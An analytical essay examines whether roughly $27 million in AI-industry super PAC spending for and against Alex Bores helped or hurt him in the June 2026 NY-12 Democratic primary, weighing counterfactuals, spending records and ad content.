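# Did AI super PAC money help or hurt Alex Bores in the 2026 NY-12 primary?

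## The race, the two sides and what "helped or hurt" means

On June 23, 2026, Micah Lasher beat Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for the US House seat in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), in the middle of Manhattan. Lasher won about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to the Associated Press count in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Both men were members of the New York State Assembly. Bores had co-written a state law on the safety of advanced AI, which brought the AI industry's political money into the race. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that groups opposing Bores spent $8 million, while rival groups with AI and technology donors spent $19 million supporting him.

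The simplest reading of the result is that the attacks worked. Others argue that they backfired and helped a little-known assemblyman come within four points of the nomination, that the two sides' money cancelled out, or that the money from his own backers made him lose. People making these claims are comparing the real election with different hypothetical ones, and much of the disagreement comes from not saying which.

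### The district and the candidates

NY-12 runs north from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to the NPR report *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026). Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who had sat in the House since 1992, was retiring. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, so the winner of the Democratic primary can expect to win the seat in November.

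New York's primaries are closed, so only registered Democrats could vote in this one. New York City lets voters rank candidates in its primaries for mayor and city council, but in congressional primaries voters choose one candidate, and whoever gets the most votes wins, even without a majority. A voter who switches from Bores to Lasher widens the gap between them by two votes, while a switch from Bores to anyone else widens it by one. A four-point gap therefore amounts to about two voters in a hundred if the ads moved people directly between the two front-runners, or four in a hundred if they moved people between Bores and the rest of the field.

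Eight Democrats ran, and four of them got most of the attention. Lasher had once worked for Nadler, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described him as Nadler's chosen successor. Bores, 35, represented part of the Upper East Side. He has a master's degree in computer science and had worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He says he left over its work for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, is best known as a critic of Donald Trump and built his campaign around impeaching him.

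### The RAISE Act and the choice of a first target

Bores's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in a fairly strict form in June 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. They would have to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They could not release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon made with the model's help. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

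Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating weaker terms. The replacement text, in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the 72-hour reports and the duty to publish a safety plan. It puts the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

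Leading the Future is a political network funded by AI investors and executives. On November 17, 2025, between those two versions, its heads announced that Bores would be the first candidate they opposed. In a statement that CNBC reported and Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reposted, they said his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. The network wants Congress to set one national standard and argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. It does not oppose all regulation. It accepted the weaker RAISE Act, according to *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, an Associated Press report by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), but it kept attacking Bores and calling his views extreme.

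Defeating Bores was never likely to send an opponent of AI regulation to Congress. Lasher is the first co-sponsor listed in the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, the legislature's own record of the bill, and he also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Schlossberg called the act "watered down". Leading the Future endorsed none of Bores's rivals. The more natural explanation for targeting him is deterrence, since other politicians would see what happened to the man who wrote the law. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Whether the money deterred other politicians is a separate question from whether it lost Bores votes.

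### Who paid

Nearly all the money at issue went into independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission's guide *Understanding independent expenditures* defines these as spending on messages that expressly call for the election or defeat of a particular candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. The law sets no limit on the amount. A super PAC is a political committee that exists to make such expenditures. It may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it has to report its donors and its spending. Because coordination is banned, Bores could neither direct the groups that supported him nor lawfully arrange with them what their ads would say.

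Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity also donated. The network's affiliate Think Big paid for the ads against Bores. Journalists often use "OpenAI" as shorthand for the network and its backers, but Brockman's donations are personal. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* reported that the company has distanced itself from his support for the network.

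Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First, the main network on the other side, in response to Leading the Future. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Carson said he wanted candidates to be able to take up AI policy without fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up". The network consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and several super PACs. One of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent the most in support of Bores.

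Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Sources differ on what that gift could pay for. The headline of Bloomberg Government's same-day report, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described it as campaign money. Anthropic's own announcement (2026) mentioned public education and policy but no limit on election spending. In July, four weeks after the primary, the company gave another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). If so, other donors paid for the pro-Bores ads. Carson told Brown and colleagues that he had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, and a week after the primary the group put its total at more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group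 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But a large gift for education can free other donations for campaigns, so even with the restriction, there might have been fewer pro-Bores ads without Anthropic's February gift.

A third donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, separately pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores and set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back.

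Below, "attack spending" means Think Big's independent expenditures against Bores, and "supporting spending" means independent expenditures for him by groups with AI or technology donors. Neither term includes Michael Bloomberg's $10 million in support of Lasher.

### Compared with what?

Saying that money helped or hurt Bores means comparing his actual result with a counterfactual, the result he would have had if someone had not spent it. There are at least three such counterfactuals, and they should be considered separately.

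- **No attack spending.** Leading the Future exists but stays out of NY-12. Bores's supporters spend whatever they would have spent anyway.
- **Attack spending but no supporting spending.** Think Big runs its ads and no AI or technology donor answers them.
- **Neither.** The candidates and their other backers fight it out without AI money.

Comparing the real result with the election without the attacks shows whether they hurt Bores on balance. Comparing it with the election in which his backers spent nothing shows whether their money helped him. Comparing it with the election without any AI money shows whether that money as a whole changed anything.

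The no-attack case is awkward because the supporting spending was partly a response to the attacks. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Lasher gets 35% in every case, and Bores's share depends on the ads as follows:

| Invented case | Bores's share |
|---|---|
| Neither side spends | 30% |
| Attacks, no support | 27% |
| Attacks and support | 33% |

The attack ads work as intended and lower Bores's vote share by three points. The supporting ads raise it by six, and he loses with 33%.

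Whether the attacks hurt him depends on what his supporters would have spent without them, even if the ads and the final vote are the same. Suppose his supporters spent money only because of the attacks. Without the attacks, neither side would have run ads and he would have received 30% of the vote. The attacks then raised his share by three points, to 33%, because they provoked spending that gained him more votes than the attack ads lost him, even though every attack ad lost him votes. Now suppose his supporters had planned to spend the same amount from the start. Without the attacks, he would have received 36% and won, so the attacks lost him the seat.

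More generally, let *d* be the points Bores lost directly because of the attacks, *b* the points he gained from the support, and *r* the share of that gain that would not have come without the attacks. If the effects simply add up, the attacks helped him on balance when *r* × *b* is greater than *d*. In the example, *r* would have to be above one half.

All three numbers are hard to estimate for the real race, and even their signs are uncertain. Attacks can make a candidate famous, or give voters who distrust the attacker a reason to like him. On the day Leading the Future announced its target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that backed the RAISE Act, called the attacks "a badge of honor". If enough voters agreed, *d* was negative and the attacks helped Bores even without any spending by his supporters. A backlash is a gain that the attack itself causes. Some people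 also call the rival money a backlash, which is reasonable as long as they remember that in that case the ads for Bores persuaded the voters.

The spending in support of Bores may have hurt him. Rivals used it to portray him as beholden to one company, and Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". If that criticism cost him more votes than the supporting ads won, *b* was negative, and any supporting money the attacks drew in hurt him.

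There is some evidence that *r* was well above zero. Larsen told Brown and colleagues that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates, though a donor has reason to present his spending as self-defence. The timing is also consistent with his account. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported a first $450,000 from the Public First side in February, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million. But Public First had pledged $50 million to help candidates who favoured AI regulation, and the author of one of the first state AI safety laws was an obvious candidate for that support. Some support would probably have come regardless, but probably much less than $19 million.

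For the same reason, Bores's defeat does not prove that the attacks hurt him. In the first version of the invented example, he loses even though the attacks helped him. He had other reasons to lose. Lasher had Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's money, and The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* pointed out before the vote that some Democrats might not forgive Bores for his years at Palantir.

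A rise in the polls also does not prove that the attacks helped. Bores began the race with single-digit support in some polls and ended with more than a third of the vote, but first-time congressional candidates usually start low because few voters have heard of them, and they can gain as undecided voters make up their minds. Lasher started about as low and finished higher. Crediting the attacks with Bores's rise would call for evidence that he gained more than a similar candidate would have without them, preferably before the supporting ads had reached many voters.

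## What analysts and the rival groups concluded after the vote

Bores conceded on election night, and people on both sides of the race, along with the reporters who had covered it, soon began to explain the result. They mostly relied on the same few facts, which were that he had started low in the polls, both sides had spent heavily, and he had lost narrowly. Several of them also had a stake in what other politicians would conclude from the race, so it makes sense to consider what each speaker stood to gain and what evidence they offered.

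The simplest view was that the attacks beat Bores, but there were four others. One was that the attacks helped him, either by rallying voters to him or by drawing in money on his side. Another was that the attacks lost him about as many votes as the supporting ads won him. Some of his critics suggested that his backers' money hurt him. Some observers thought that none of the AI money mattered much, because other things decided the race.

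The second and fourth readings are easy to confuse because, in both, the result would have been about the same without any AI money. But if two strong effects cancelled out, Bores would have done much worse if only the groups attacking him had spent money, and much better if only the groups supporting him had. If the money mattered little, he would have done about the same in either case.

### Did the attackers get what they paid for?

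Yildirim (2026) wrote in *AI Super PAC's First Major Target Loses New York Congressional Primary* that the AI lobby had spent millions on a campaign against Bores and that on election day "they got what they paid for". She based this on his defeat and on earlier polls in which he and Lasher had seemed to be running head to head. In a race that close, $8 million of attacks could easily have decided the result.

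Rogelberg wrote two days later that Lasher had been expected to beat Bores. If that is right, Bores would probably have lost without the attacks, so his defeat is very weak evidence that they worked. The argument that they did therefore depends heavily on where the race stood in the polls before the last weeks. Yildirim also wrote that the super PAC had won its fight against Bores but "didn't win the whole race". That fits the record of the winner, who had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target.

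### Calvin's case for a backlash

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued the opposite most strongly. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The Information put the gap at 5,000 votes.

Calvin had an obvious reason to say this. Groups like his need legislators willing to write AI safety bills, and those legislators will be braver if they believe an industry attack nearly put Bores in Congress. He may still be right, but his evidence is only a before-and-after comparison. Seven months of campaigning and $19 million of supporting spending came in between, and he offered no estimate of how Bores would have done without the attacks.

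Calvin also didn't say whether he meant a backlash among voters or was counting the donors who came to Bores's defence. The second interpretation is easier to believe, because Chris Larsen said the attacks had prompted him to spend, but it doesn't imply that the attack ads themselves won Bores any votes.

Public First had made much the same argument as Calvin in March, when it looked as though Bores might win, so Calvin at least didn't invent it to excuse the defeat. *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, from the AI politics publication Transformer, reported a Public First Action poll that had Bores one point ahead of Lasher. The group said that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million to "smear" him and that his lead was "the result". Transformer put the attack spending by then at $1.95 million and the Public First side's spending for Bores at $602,208.

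The March claim is more interesting than the June one because the attackers had by then outspent Public First's groups by about three to one. If Bores really had moved into the lead, the supporting ads are a less likely explanation than they would be later. But the evidence was an internal poll showing a one-point lead, released by a group that was spending money to elect him. Transformer's headline indicates that the other side was claiming the lead too.

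Reporters with no side in the fight also thought the money had made Bores better known. In a story carried by WYSU (2026) and updated after the vote, NPR wrote that the ads, mailers and texts had "primarily served to raise Bores' profile in a crowded field". In May, Tina Nguyen of The Verge had written that Anthropic and OpenAI had "Streisand-effected" an obscure assemblyman into the poster child for AI safety regulation. The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

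This gives Calvin some support, but less than it first appears. NPR was describing the large volume of messages both for and against Bores, and Nguyen was writing about a feud with two sides. Neither separated the effect of the attacks from that of the supporting ads. In a field of eight, a candidate nobody has heard of will get few votes, so having his name on television every night has some value. But a voter who first hears of Bores from an attack ad also hears the accusation, so the attacks could have made him well known and still lost him votes.

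### What Leading the Future's silence is worth

Calvin's second argument was based on Leading the Future's response to Bores's defeat. When Axios asked about the result, the organisation's co-founder Josh Vlasto did not celebrate, but said it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework for AI "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin called this response "perhaps the most remarkable sign", and added, "I think they know they were not responsible for it."

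Leading the Future's silence supports Calvin's conclusion only if the group was more likely to keep quiet when it thought it had failed than when it thought it had succeeded. It would have had nothing to boast about if it thought it had failed, but it might also have kept quiet if it thought it had succeeded. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so boasting would have led people to ask what the $8 million had achieved. He was also about to become a congressman with a vote on AI law, and a public celebration might have annoyed him. And if a super PAC funded by technology investors had boasted about defeating a Democrat, its next target could have used the boast to raise money.

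One argument supports Calvin's view, though he didn't make it himself. Attacks meant to deter other politicians work better if somebody claims credit for them, and the heads of Leading the Future had readily named Bores in public as their first target. It is a little odd that they went quiet once they had apparently carried out the threat. But they hardly needed to announce it, since headlines the next day reported that the super PAC's first major target had lost.

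Leading the Future's silence is decent evidence that it saw no advantage in boasting, but very weak evidence about what it thought its ads had done. Even if Calvin was right and the group's leaders privately believed they had not caused the defeat, they might have thought that Lasher would have won anyway, which is very different from thinking that their ads had helped Bores.

Leading the Future's later spending is probably a better guide to its opinion of the strategy. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in Transformer, reported that the group had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million opposing Bores. Its most recent spending had gone mostly to uncompetitive races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis of the networks' spending for The Intercept, *AI Tried to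 Buy the Midterms* (2026), reported that the group had held back from competitive general election races although its network had $34 million in hand.

The network's later spending fits with disappointment over NY-12 but is not strong evidence of it. If its leaders had thought they had found a reliable way to beat candidates, they would probably have used it again in close races that autumn. But they had other reasons to be careful. The network had received no new donations in the third quarter, and Hashim and Irwin reported that Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. A group in that position might save its money whatever it thought about Bores. Attacking a candidate in a general election, unlike in a Democratic primary, also helps the other party and offends donors who support the candidate's party.

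### A draw between the sponsors

The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw the morning after the vote. It described Bores as a man "whose popularity surged after being targeted" and who then narrowly lost. Adam Kovacevich gave Rogelberg a similar verdict. He thought Public First had wanted to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion" and now couldn't, while Leading the Future had failed to stop the election of a Democrat who favoured regulation.

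The Verge and Kovacevich assessed whether each sponsor got what it wanted, not how many votes its ads moved, so their conclusions don't show that the two sides' ads cancelled out. Even if Public First's ads gained Bores ten points, the group missed its goal because he came second. Leading the Future could have caused his defeat and still been unhappy with the man who won.

Bores's supporters spent $19 million and his attackers spent $8 million, so for the ads to cancel out in votes, each dollar spent against him would have had to move, on average, more than twice as many votes as each dollar spent for him. This is possible, since the first few million dollars of advertising may well have more effect than the last few million, and an attack may be more memorable than praise. But neither a draw on policy nor a narrow defeat is evidence that the attack ads were that much more effective.

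Kovacevich, who used to work on public policy at Google and now heads a technology trade group, has his own position in this dispute. He traced the fight to Anthropic's support for state AI laws and told Rogelberg that without that effort "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". A supporter of the RAISE Act would more likely trace it to the $100 million that launched Leading the Future. Still, Kovacevich favored neither network in judging the race, and he was more cautious than most, saying it was "still pretty early" to call either side's strategy a complete success or a complete failure.

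Axios judged the race by what it would teach future candidates. It concluded that challenging the AI industry "isn't proving politically toxic", and also pointed to Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah who had openly attacked AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate. That conclusion seems fair, since Bores got 35% of the vote in a crowded primary after months of attacks, which clearly had not ruined him. But the attacks may still have lowered his share by a few points, enough to lose him the race.

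### Lasher and the money behind Bores

Lasher, the winner, told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an unusual interest in the seat, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Speaking from the podium, he then promised, according to Rogelberg, to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

Lasher's speech was not quite fair to the companies, since super PACs and individual donors had paid for the ads. But he described the race as many voters had probably seen it, with a giant company on each side and Bores in between.

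The view that his backers' money hurt Bores rests on that picture. If he looked like one company's candidate, some voters who agreed with him about AI might have preferred somebody who owed nothing to either company. Lasher had encouraged that impression. In a debate about three weeks before the vote, he attacked Bores over money from Anthropic and from cryptocurrency (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*).

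Lasher's attack in the debate is better evidence than his victory speech. The speech couldn't win him votes in the primary, and a new nominee risks nothing by declaring his independence from companies that didn't support him. Debate time is short and the stakes are high, so Lasher must have thought the attack would work. Candidates often have polling to help them choose their attacks, but they are also often wrong about what voters care about. Lasher also didn't indicate how many voters he thought had turned away from Bores for this reason.

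Lasher's own billionaire backing should also have weakened the attack. Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, so voters who disliked billionaires' money in politics had no obvious reason to move from Bores to Lasher. They might have gone to Conway or Schlossberg instead, which would have helped Lasher only half as much as a direct switch. The backers' money could have lost Bores the seat only if it put off a fair number of voters, or if the voters it put off cared about AI companies in particular. The ads it paid for would also have to have won him fewer votes than the criticism lost him. All of this is possible, but nobody quoted after the vote produced evidence that it had happened.

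### Did voters care about AI?

Kovacevich doubted that AI had swayed many voters. "I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters," he told Rogelberg, who supported this with two national surveys. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, Democratic analyst David Shor's polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue. Rogelberg also mentioned Lasher's other advantages and noted that it is hard to say whether super PAC spending decides any election.

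These surveys cast serious doubt on a backlash against the AI industry in particular. If most voters disliked AI but seldom thought about it when voting, few would choose a congressman because the industry opposed him. Calvin could reply that Manhattan Democrats aren't typical of the country, and that by June they had heard far more about AI than most Americans had. He could also say that voters might have been reacting to billionaires in general. For example, when the progressive group Our Revolution endorsed Bores, it emphasized the "tech oligarchs" trying to defeat him as much as AI itself.

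The surveys are much weaker evidence about whether the money mattered. A group whose donors care about AI can attack a candidate on any subject, and if voters don't care about AI, it has good reason to choose a different one. The ads supporting Bores could likewise have been about rents or Donald Trump. Anyone who concludes that AI money had little effect because voters rank AI 29th is assuming that the ads worked only through voters' opinions about AI. Whether that is true depends on what the ads contained.

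This reading also needs the least explanation of the four. Lasher had the retiring congressman's support and a rich former mayor's money, and he won as expected. But an expected result can come about in many ways, including through two large effects that happened to cancel out.

### Second thoughts by the autumn

By October, discussion had moved from the election result to which side was winning the argument over AI. Hashim and Irwin called Lasher's victory "hardly a win for Leading the Future" because he had recently endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. They also thought the network had underestimated how much AI safety money, some of it from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, "would spring into action to oppose them". If that applied to NY-12, a good part of the spending in support of Bores was a response to the attacks, which strengthens the case that the attacks indirectly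 helped him.

Transformer was hardly neutral by this point, as its article credited the magazine's own reporting with helping to stir up the staff backlash that led Brockman to withdraw his donation. The article also attributed much of the network's trouble to incidents of AI systems going wrong in the preceding months, and to the public reaction. Those incidents may well have made Leading the Future's position harder to defend by October, but they are not evidence of how people voted in June. Neither are the results of the November general election, in which most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called those losses "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

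In July Bores discussed the campaign with two Lawfare editors on the legal publication's podcast, *Scaling Laws*. The episode's introduction (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributed both the support and the opposition to his decision to build his platform around AI policy, rather than treating the support as a reaction to the attacks. If so, Public First and the other donors might have helped him even if Leading the Future had never mentioned him, and the attacks would get much less credit for the ads that supported him.

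Bores told The Intercept in October that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny reported. He lost the race and still cares about the issue, so it is natural for him to look for some good in the spending. He may be right, but the attacks could still have cost him the seat. The absence of his own vote from a short remark is not an admission about how the spending affected it, and Calvin made the mistake of reading Vlasto's omission that way.

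## Spending records and ads: did the two sides cancel out?

Whether the attacks backfired or the two sides cancelled out depends partly on how much each group spent at each stage of the race and on the content of the ads. The spending is well documented because super PACs must notify the FEC within a day or two of any large independent expenditure, and each notice includes a running total for the candidate.

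### Who spent what, and when

Think Big started spending well before Public First's side did. It spent nearly $120,000 on its first ad against Bores in December and $326,000 on a second in January, according to City & State (2026). By mid-February it had spent $1.22 million since the new year, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), or about $1.3 million including the December ad. Public First's side made its first purchase a few days later.

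The attackers then seem to have slowed. In a May complaint, the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) put the cost of the attack ads at just over $2.4 million, only about $500,000 more than in early March. Bores's supporters overtook them during the spring. In the first days of June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.50 million for him and $4.17 million against. Think Big then spent more than $2 million in about a week, so by June 9 the two sides were roughly level again.

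Most of the final spending advantage of Bores's supporters came in the last two weeks. On June 17, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the attackers had spent $7.6 million and the supporters more than $10 million. After the vote, The Verge used FEC data to put the final figures at $8.15 million for the attackers and $19.26 million for the supporters.

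| 2026 | Attack spending | Supporting spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.3 million | $0.45 million (first Public First purchase) | FEC, Bloomberg Government |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | Transformer |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer |
| June 9 | about $6.6 million | at least $6.4 million | FEC, FEC |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million | over $10 million | Brown and colleagues |
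| Final | $8.15 million | $19.26 million | The Verge |

The supporting figure for June 9 is a minimum because it adds Jobs and Democracy PAC's total on that date to what the other two groups had spent by early June.

About half of the attack spending and more than 70% of the supporting spending came in the last three weeks, so the totals of $19 million against $8 million poorly describe most of the campaign. The attackers were far ahead until early March, and the two sides were still about level two weeks before the vote.

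Spending in the last week was very lopsided by date of purchase. From June 15 to June 22, Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists about $3.7 million spent in support of Bores and a single purchase by Think Big, a $70,738 mailing. But a group can pay in advance for ads that run until election day, so Think Big's ads may well have stayed on the air. Jobs and Democracy PAC put about $2.5 million of its spending that week into digital ads and most of the rest into television and newspapers.

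### The groups behind Bores

Three groups accounted for the spending in support of Bores. In early June, Transformer reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.01 million, Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back $1.90 million, and Dream NYC $581,549. Dream NYC had started with a large donation from one Anthropic employee, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026).

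The final split is less certain. The day after the vote, West Side Spirit put the Public First side's share at about $11 million, which would leave about $8 million for the other two groups. That looks too high, since Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million and Dream NYC had spent little by June. Jobs and Democracy PAC probably spent between $11 million and $15 million on Bores.

Both sides' super PACs got most of their money from a parent organisation. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October, with $24.5 million from Leading the Future and the rest from the venture capitalist Ron Conway, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about $19.5 million of it from Public First's organisations, according to the Transformer tracker. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC and has to name its donors. Public First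 Action's donors are harder to trace because nonprofits like it generally don't have to name them.

A fourth group, the Guardrails Alliance, should be counted separately. Wimbish (2026) reports in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that its funders included two teachers' and professors' unions, the progressive Working Families Party, and individual tech workers. It bought its first ads for Bores five days before the vote. Wimbish gave the cost as $250,000, while the purchases listed by Citation Needed add up to $285,000. Either amount is small next to the rest of the spending, but why the group was formed matters to the argument that the other money hurt Bores.

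### Why the published totals differ

Reports of the total AI money in the race range from about $21 million to nearly $28 million, mostly because of timing. The spending that Brown and colleagues reported on June 17, plus Larsen's $3.5 million pledge, comes to about $21 million, but the supporters bought millions of dollars' worth of ads around and after that date.

The higher totals differ mainly in which groups they include. The Verge's two final figures add up to $27.41 million. On the day of the vote, Nguyen gave a total of $27.83 million, including $19.4 million for Bores from the groups with wealthy tech donors and $8.15 million against him. That leaves about $280,000, almost exactly what the Guardrails Alliance spent. The rest of the gap, between Nguyen's $19.4 million and The Verge's $19.26 million, may come from later corrections, since groups often report estimates first.

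More worryingly, some purchases may be listed more than once. Citation Needed's list has six Jobs and Democracy PAC entries for exactly $294,142 and five for $114,285. These could be equal instalments, different ads with the same budget, or repeat reports of the same purchase. Counting each repeated amount in the last week only once would cut the supporting total by about $2.5 million, but Bores's supporters would still have spent about twice as much as Think Big.

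Double counting on that scale is unlikely, given the group's total spending. By the end of September it had spent $20.07 million in total, according to Transformer, and had reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures across all races. If millions of dollars of those reported purchases had never happened, the group would have had to spend the money on something else, and a super PAC of this kind has few other large costs.

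Bores used a different number, $10 million, in the title of his article in The Nation a week before the vote, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026). That figure matches what his supporters said Leading the Future had pledged to spend, but the group actually spent about $1.8 million less.

### Bloomberg's money

None of these totals includes money from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, for whom Lasher had once worked. In March he planned to spend about $5 million on Lasher, according to Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026), which cited The New York Times. He ended up giving twice that. The FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for a super PAC called Stand for New York shows a second $5 million from him on May 14 and no other donor. The PAC had reported spending $8.47 million for Lasher by June 8, according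 to a later FEC notice.

Outside spending totaled more than $39 million, according to FEC records cited in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). The AI groups, the Guardrails Alliance and Bloomberg together accounted for nearly $38 million of that. Hardly any outside money went to the other six candidates.

Counting Bloomberg's $10 million, outside money was close to balanced between the front-runners. His money and the attack spending came to about $18 million, all of it useful to Lasher, while Bores's tech supporters spent about $19 million. But that doesn't mean the AI money cancelled out. If neither AI network had entered the race, Lasher might still have had Bloomberg's $10 million, and Bores would have had to answer it from his own campaign funds.

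Bloomberg might have given less if Bores's supporters had spent less. He doubled his contribution after two months in which they had been spending more, and he may have been reacting to them, though the filings don't give his reasons. If he was, their spending also brought Lasher more money, which would have offset some of the benefit to Bores.

### What the ads were about

The first attack ad, a 42-second spot that ran in December, was about the RAISE Act. It warned of "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would crush innovation and cost New York jobs, according to the Politico Magazine article *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. It also linked Bores to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. The ad then cut to Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned cryptocurrency fraudster who had been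 one of the movement's main funders.

The second ad, six weeks later, left out AI policy and attacked Bores over his job at Palantir. The narrator said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores says he never worked on the company's ICE contract, and he sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of false statements. The ad didn't mention that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

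Josh Vlasto explained the change of subject to Politico, saying, "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." ICE raids across the country and a killing by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news at the time. In early February, Leading the Future returned to the subject with a video about donations to Bores from Palantir employees. By June, Think Big was running a television ad that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*).

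Bores's supporters mostly talked about who was attacking him. Public First's first ad, in February, began with "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". In one of the June ads, a robotic voice played an AI super PAC that "Trump's megadonors" had funded to destroy Bores. The Guardrails Alliance told voters that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat. Another of the June ads instead presented Bores as a champion of the working class.

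Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ads on each side mentioned AI policy. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the attack ads left out AI safety because the attackers' position was so unpopular. That is wrong about the first ad, which cost less than 2% of what Think Big eventually spent, but roughly right about the later ads that journalists described. Before the first ad ran, Bores told Politico, "I’m sure they won’t come after me on AI".

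Voters may have ranked AI low among their concerns, but that is not a good reason to think the money had little effect. The attackers chose a subject that Manhattan Democrats cared about a great deal. The supporters used AI mainly to identify a villain, whose link to Trump was probably more persuasive in this district than the AI issue itself. A voter could respond to either message without an opinion about the RAISE Act.

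### Could $8 million have cancelled $19 million?

Supporters spent about 2.4 times as much as the attackers, so the two sides could have cancelled out only if the attack ads had a much larger effect per dollar.

Diminishing returns would narrow that gap. If, for illustration, the effect of advertising grew with the square root of spending, four times the money would have only twice the effect. The supporters' extra money would then have given them about 1.5 times the attackers' effect, rather than 2.4 times. The two sides would have canceled out if the attack ads were about 1.5 times as effective as the supporting ads at the same level of spending, which isn't absurd.

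The attacks may have been more powerful than the supporting ads. The Palantir ads made a specific, alarming charge about something Democrats already cared about, and the best-known supporting ads attacked the sponsors of that charge instead of answering it. Nguyen also cited an informal canvass by The New Yorker in which residents were just as concerned about other issues, such as the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the future of the Democratic Party. An ad about a fight between super PACs may have seemed remote to them.

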